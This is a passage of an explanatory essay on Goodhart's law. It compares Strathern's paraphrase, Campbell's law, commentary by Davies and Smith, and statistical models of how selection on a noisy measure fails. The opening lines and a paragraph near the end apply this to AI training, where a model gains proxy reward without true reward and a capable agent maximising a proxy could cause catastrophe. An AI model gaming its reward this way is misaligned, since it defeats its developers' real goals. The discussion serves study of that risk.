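If α is 2 and the true reward rises by 0.1, the proxy should rise by 0.2. If the proxy rises by 0.5 instead, the model has gained 0.3 of proxy reward without the matching true reward. The Bank of England's equation for M3 failed in a similar way.

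## Whether the paraphrase distorts the original claim

Strathern's paraphrase replaces Goodhart's regularity with a measure and his control with a target, and it drops his "tend to".

Goodhart's law and Strathern's paraphrase overlap, but neither contains the other, although Landgrebe and Smith call the paraphrase a generalisation. A generalisation would cover every case of Goodhart's law, and the British episode of 1972 and 1973 is a doubtful fit because the banks that broke the M3 relationship had no target figure to reach. Strathern's example of the 2.1 is an equally doubtful case of Goodhart's law, because nobody was using degree classes to control something else.

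### Davies's thermostat

Dan Davies has argued twice in his newsletter, Back of Mind, that the rewording was a mistake. In an early post, *goodhart as epistemologist*, he offers two counterexamples. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and also aims at a set temperature, yet its reading is still a good guide to how warm the room is. A campaign against smallpox can aim to reduce the number of infections, and that number is still a very good measure of whether the campaign is working.

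Davies adds that Goodhart can't have been against targets in general. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, from April 2026, he says that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. Davies gives no source for this. Even if he is right, it shows only that Goodhart accepted some targets, and he could have done so while expecting the measures to become less reliable.

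Davies takes the law to be about proxies, such as the intermediate targets of the 1970s. He names M0, the narrowest measure of money, as the one that failed in Britain; it was actually M3, but this doesn't affect his reasoning. His remedy is to target what you care about directly, as central banks did when they largely gave up intermediate targets and aimed at inflation itself. He thinks people who complain about "teaching to the test" should complain instead that the test doesn't cover the outcomes they want.

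The economist Scott Sumner understands the law in the same way. He proposes that the American central bank target nominal GDP, the total value of what the economy produces at current prices. In *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, on The Money Illusion, he answers a reader who worried that the number would then lose its meaning. Sumner replies that the law applies to intermediate targets. If M2, a broad measure of money, had moved closely with nominal GDP and the bank began to target M2, the link would weaken. He considers this one of the best arguments for targeting nominal GDP directly.

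In his 2026 post, Davies goes further, writing that direct measurements of what an organisation produces and uses up are "not proxies for anything and they can't be gamed". He therefore recommends the management theorist Stafford Beer's "resource bargain", in which a manager tells a unit what to produce and how much it may spend, and leaves the rest to the unit. Davies admits that few managers have people they can trust this far. He advises the rest to use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and treat a bad number as a reason to investigate.

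A reader of Back of Mind replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only the cases that are detected or reported. Officials could lower the number detected by testing less, and the number reported by threatening the people who send in reports. Something similar happened in American schools, according to a 2018 opinion column in Education Week. The federal No Child Left Behind Act required the tracking of school violence to identify "persistently dangerous" schools. In hundreds of districts, the number of reported incidents fell nearly to zero because many schools stopped reporting them.

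Davies accepts that a count can be inaccurate, but he regards that as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. That distinction is hard to maintain when the target causes the inaccuracy. If reports of violence used to rise and fall with actual violence, that was a regularity, and it collapsed when the government relied on it for control. A measure can therefore be more or less direct. The thermostat is unusually safe because the heating can change the reading only by warming the air around the sensor. As a safeguard in less safe cases, the same reader suggested that a central bank can answer for inflation, but someone else should compile the inflation statistics.

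Goodhart quoted Strathern's sentence without objection, which is also evidence against Davies. The evidence is weak, though, because Goodhart later returned to his own wording, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) states the law in its 1975 form.

A better defence of Strathern is that she was making a different point. Davies asks whether a number still measures what it counts, while Strathern, in her example of the 2.1, was asking whether it still distinguishes between people. A count of smallpox cases can fail her test too, because once every district truthfully reports zero, the count can't show which district has the best health service.

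### Smith's hand-washing

The economist Noah Smith had the opposite complaint, calling Goodhart's own sentence "obviously false" in *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (Noahpinion, 2013). Populations that washed their hands more had less infectious disease, and the correlation still holds now that governments make food workers wash their hands and have schools teach it. Similarly, people drive less when petrol becomes more expensive, including when a government raises the price with a tax.

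Smith gives no data for either example, and a few regularities that survive can't refute a sentence that contains "tend to". The examples are more useful for predicting which regularities will survive. One commenter pointed out that washing hands prevents disease, so more washing means less disease no matter who orders it. People buy more ice cream on hot days, but banning ice cream wouldn't cool the weather. Smith agreed that the task is to find "structural" relationships, which stay the same when policy changes.

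Another commenter said that people would lie about washing their hands if the rewards and penalties were large enough. Smith answered that they already do, but that the lying is small compared with the real increase in washing. The commenter replied that the lying might not stay small with billions at stake, just as a moderate cigarette tax reduces smoking but a very large one increases smuggling. If that is right, the damage depends on how much people stand to gain and how easily they can manipulate the number, two factors missing from both Goodhart's sentence and the paraphrase.

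Smith accepts the *Pears Cyclopaedia* version of the law, which says that financial assets become unreliable indicators once they are regulated. He thinks this is true even if nobody cheats or adapts, because a policy that works is enough to make the indicator unreliable. He compares it to "Milton Friedman's thermostat", an analogy that also helps with Davies's example. Suppose an unheated house is always 3 degrees warmer than the street, so a reading of 8 indoors means it is 5 outside. Once the owner installs heating with a thermostat set to 20, the indoor reading is 20 whatever the weather. It is still a correct measure of the room, as Davies says, but it is useless as a measure of the weather. Whether the paraphrase is true of this house therefore depends on what the reading is meant to measure, which the paraphrase doesn't specify.

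Smith's practical worry was a proposal that the Federal Reserve set interest rates by the inflation forecasts implied by market prices. He argued that those prices would then mostly reflect traders' guesses about what the Fed would do, which the Fed already knows better than they do.

### Campbell's law

Many of the examples people give of Goodhart's law fit Campbell's law at least as well. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

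Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, applied this to schools. He wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers are aiming at general competence. But when test scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also distort education. Strathern's sentence, written 21 years later and also about exams, makes very nearly the first point. The second is close to her main argument, that audit endangers the work it audits.

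So the paraphrase is closer to Campbell's remark about tests than to Goodhart's sentence about regularities, but it doesn't restate Campbell's law. Campbell expected the damage to grow as the statistic was used more, whereas the paraphrase doesn't distinguish between lesser and greater damage. Campbell's law also involves corruption, which plays no part when a 2.1 loses its value because too many people have earned it.

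*Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a short blog post, associates Goodhart's law with the value of a measure and Campbell's law with the social pressure a measure causes. It quotes the researcher Cat Hicks as saying that "most of the time we mean Campbell's law". But the post uses Strathern's wording for Goodhart's law, so it is comparing Campbell's law with her paraphrase.

Campbell may have been first. He presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, fourteen months before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Jeff Rodamar investigated the question in 2018 and concluded that Campbell had priority, citing a second presentation in October 1974 and forerunners of the idea from around 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, agree that Campbell "arguably" came first. Priority matters only if the two men had the same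 idea. There is a good case that Campbell anticipated what most people now mean by Goodhart's law, but that doesn't give him priority for Goodhart's claim about statistical regularities.

Changelog, a site for software developers, relays the writer Cedric Chin's more practical formulation, that people under pressure to reach a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Campbell's law is about the two kinds of distortion. Strathern's paraphrase, taken literally, also covers improvement, as when food workers meet a hygiene target by washing their hands.

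### Nobody cheats

A simple model shows how much of the paraphrase would hold if nobody distorted anything. Let each person's score be

M = G + e

where G is the quality that someone wants and e is an error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1, and they are independent of each other. The table shows what happens when an employer looks only at the top scorers.

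| Group | Correlation of M with G | Average M | Average G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| M more than 2 standard deviations above average | 0.32 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| M more than 3 standard deviations above average | 0.26 | 4.64 | 2.32 |

The correlation falls because the people in the top group have similar scores. The standard deviation of their scores is only 0.48, compared with 1.41 for everyone, while the standard deviation of the errors falls only from 1 to 0.75. Most of the small remaining differences in score are therefore luck. The scores are also too high, since half of the group's average score of 3.36 is error.

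M has become worse at distinguishing between people within this group, which is what Strathern said about the 2.1. Although M is a poor measure for ranking the group's members, it is a good one for selecting them. An employer who hired the group would do very well, because its members are 1.68 better than average on the quality that matters.

Errors that follow a bell curve do the employer little harm because very large ones are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine other kinds of error. They start from Strathern's sentence and ask whether M and G remain correlated among the top scorers as the cut-off gets stricter. In the weak form of the law, the correlation disappears and further selection is useless, while in the strong form it becomes negative and further selection does harm. When errors are independent of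 the goal, the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur in the tails of the two distributions.

Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution. A person with a G of 0 needs a larger error to pass a high cut-off than a person with a G of 1. But once an exponential error is known to exceed some value, the expected excess is the same whatever that value is. If they pass, both people therefore exceed the cut-off by the same amount on average, so a higher score no longer indicates a higher G. Average G stops rising, which is the weak form.

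If the errors follow a power law, in which huge values are much more common, the expected excess over the error needed to pass grows with that error. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with an exponent of 3.5, the excess is on average two-thirds of the error needed. With a cut-off of 4, a person with a G of 1 needs an error of 3 and scores 6 on average if they pass, while a person with a G of 0 needs an error of 4 and averages about 6.7. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore tend to have higher scores, which is the strong form.

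As the cut-off rises in this example, average G first increases and then falls back to what the employer would get by choosing at random. Strict selection therefore does worse than milder selection, but no worse than ignoring M. Selection can be worse than chance only if the errors depend on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which extreme errors are most likely where G is lowest, so that strict enough selection makes average G arbitrarily low.

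They also find a case that contradicts the paraphrase. If G has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, so the measure improves as selection on it becomes stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They add a "benign" form, in which the correlation goes to zero but the goal keeps improving, as it does in the table above. They also show that the outcome doesn't depend only on whether the errors have heavy tails. In one of their examples, large errors tend to go with low values of G, and strict selection drives G down to its minimum, faster when the tail of the error is lighter.

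AI researchers have taken up this work because training a model is a very powerful form of selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the weak and strong forms to argue for a limit on how hard developers should optimise general-purpose AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, and presents this result as a formal version of Strathern's sentence. But it also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy will improve on present performance if the agent's abilities are limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". In both papers the harm comes from optimising a measure too hard, which does not have to happen when a measure becomes a target.

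### Four mechanisms, and Goodhart's own model

M = G + e is also the simplest of four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. They separated them because people were using one name for failures with different causes, "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means". In their terms:

- A regressional failure is the one in the table, where selecting for a high score also selects for error.
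- An extremal failure happens when selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds, such as winds too strong for the instrument that measures them.
- A causal failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest will slow the wind.
- An adversarial failure comes from other people with aims of their own, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

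Manheim and Garrabrant define all four categories as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. This definition combines Goodhart's regularity with the paraphrase's focus on measures that people try to raise. They caution that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. However, the M3 episode partly fits both the causal and the adversarial categories, since the Bank changed the rules and the banks pursued their own interests.

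Hennessy and Goodhart model the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law. A statistician uses unmanipulated past data to build a formula that predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and then publishes it. Future applicants can then inflate the information they supply, at a known cost. The more weight the formula gives to an item, the more they inflate it. Techniques that keep the weights small, which statisticians already use to avoid fitting noise, therefore also reduce manipulation.

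Suppose the formula gives 2 points for each unit of some item, and inflating the item by *a* units takes an applicant effort worth *a*²/2 points. Applicants do best by inflating it by 2 units, which adds 4 points for effort worth 2. If the effort required is the same for everyone, everyone does this, and every prediction is 4 points too high. The old relationship between the item and the outcome has failed, much as Goodhart described in 1975. But the applicants are still in the same order, so the score distinguishes between them as well as it did before.

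The statistician can correct the predictions by subtracting 4 from everybody's score, but the applicants will keep inflating the item because anyone who stopped would then score 4 points too low.
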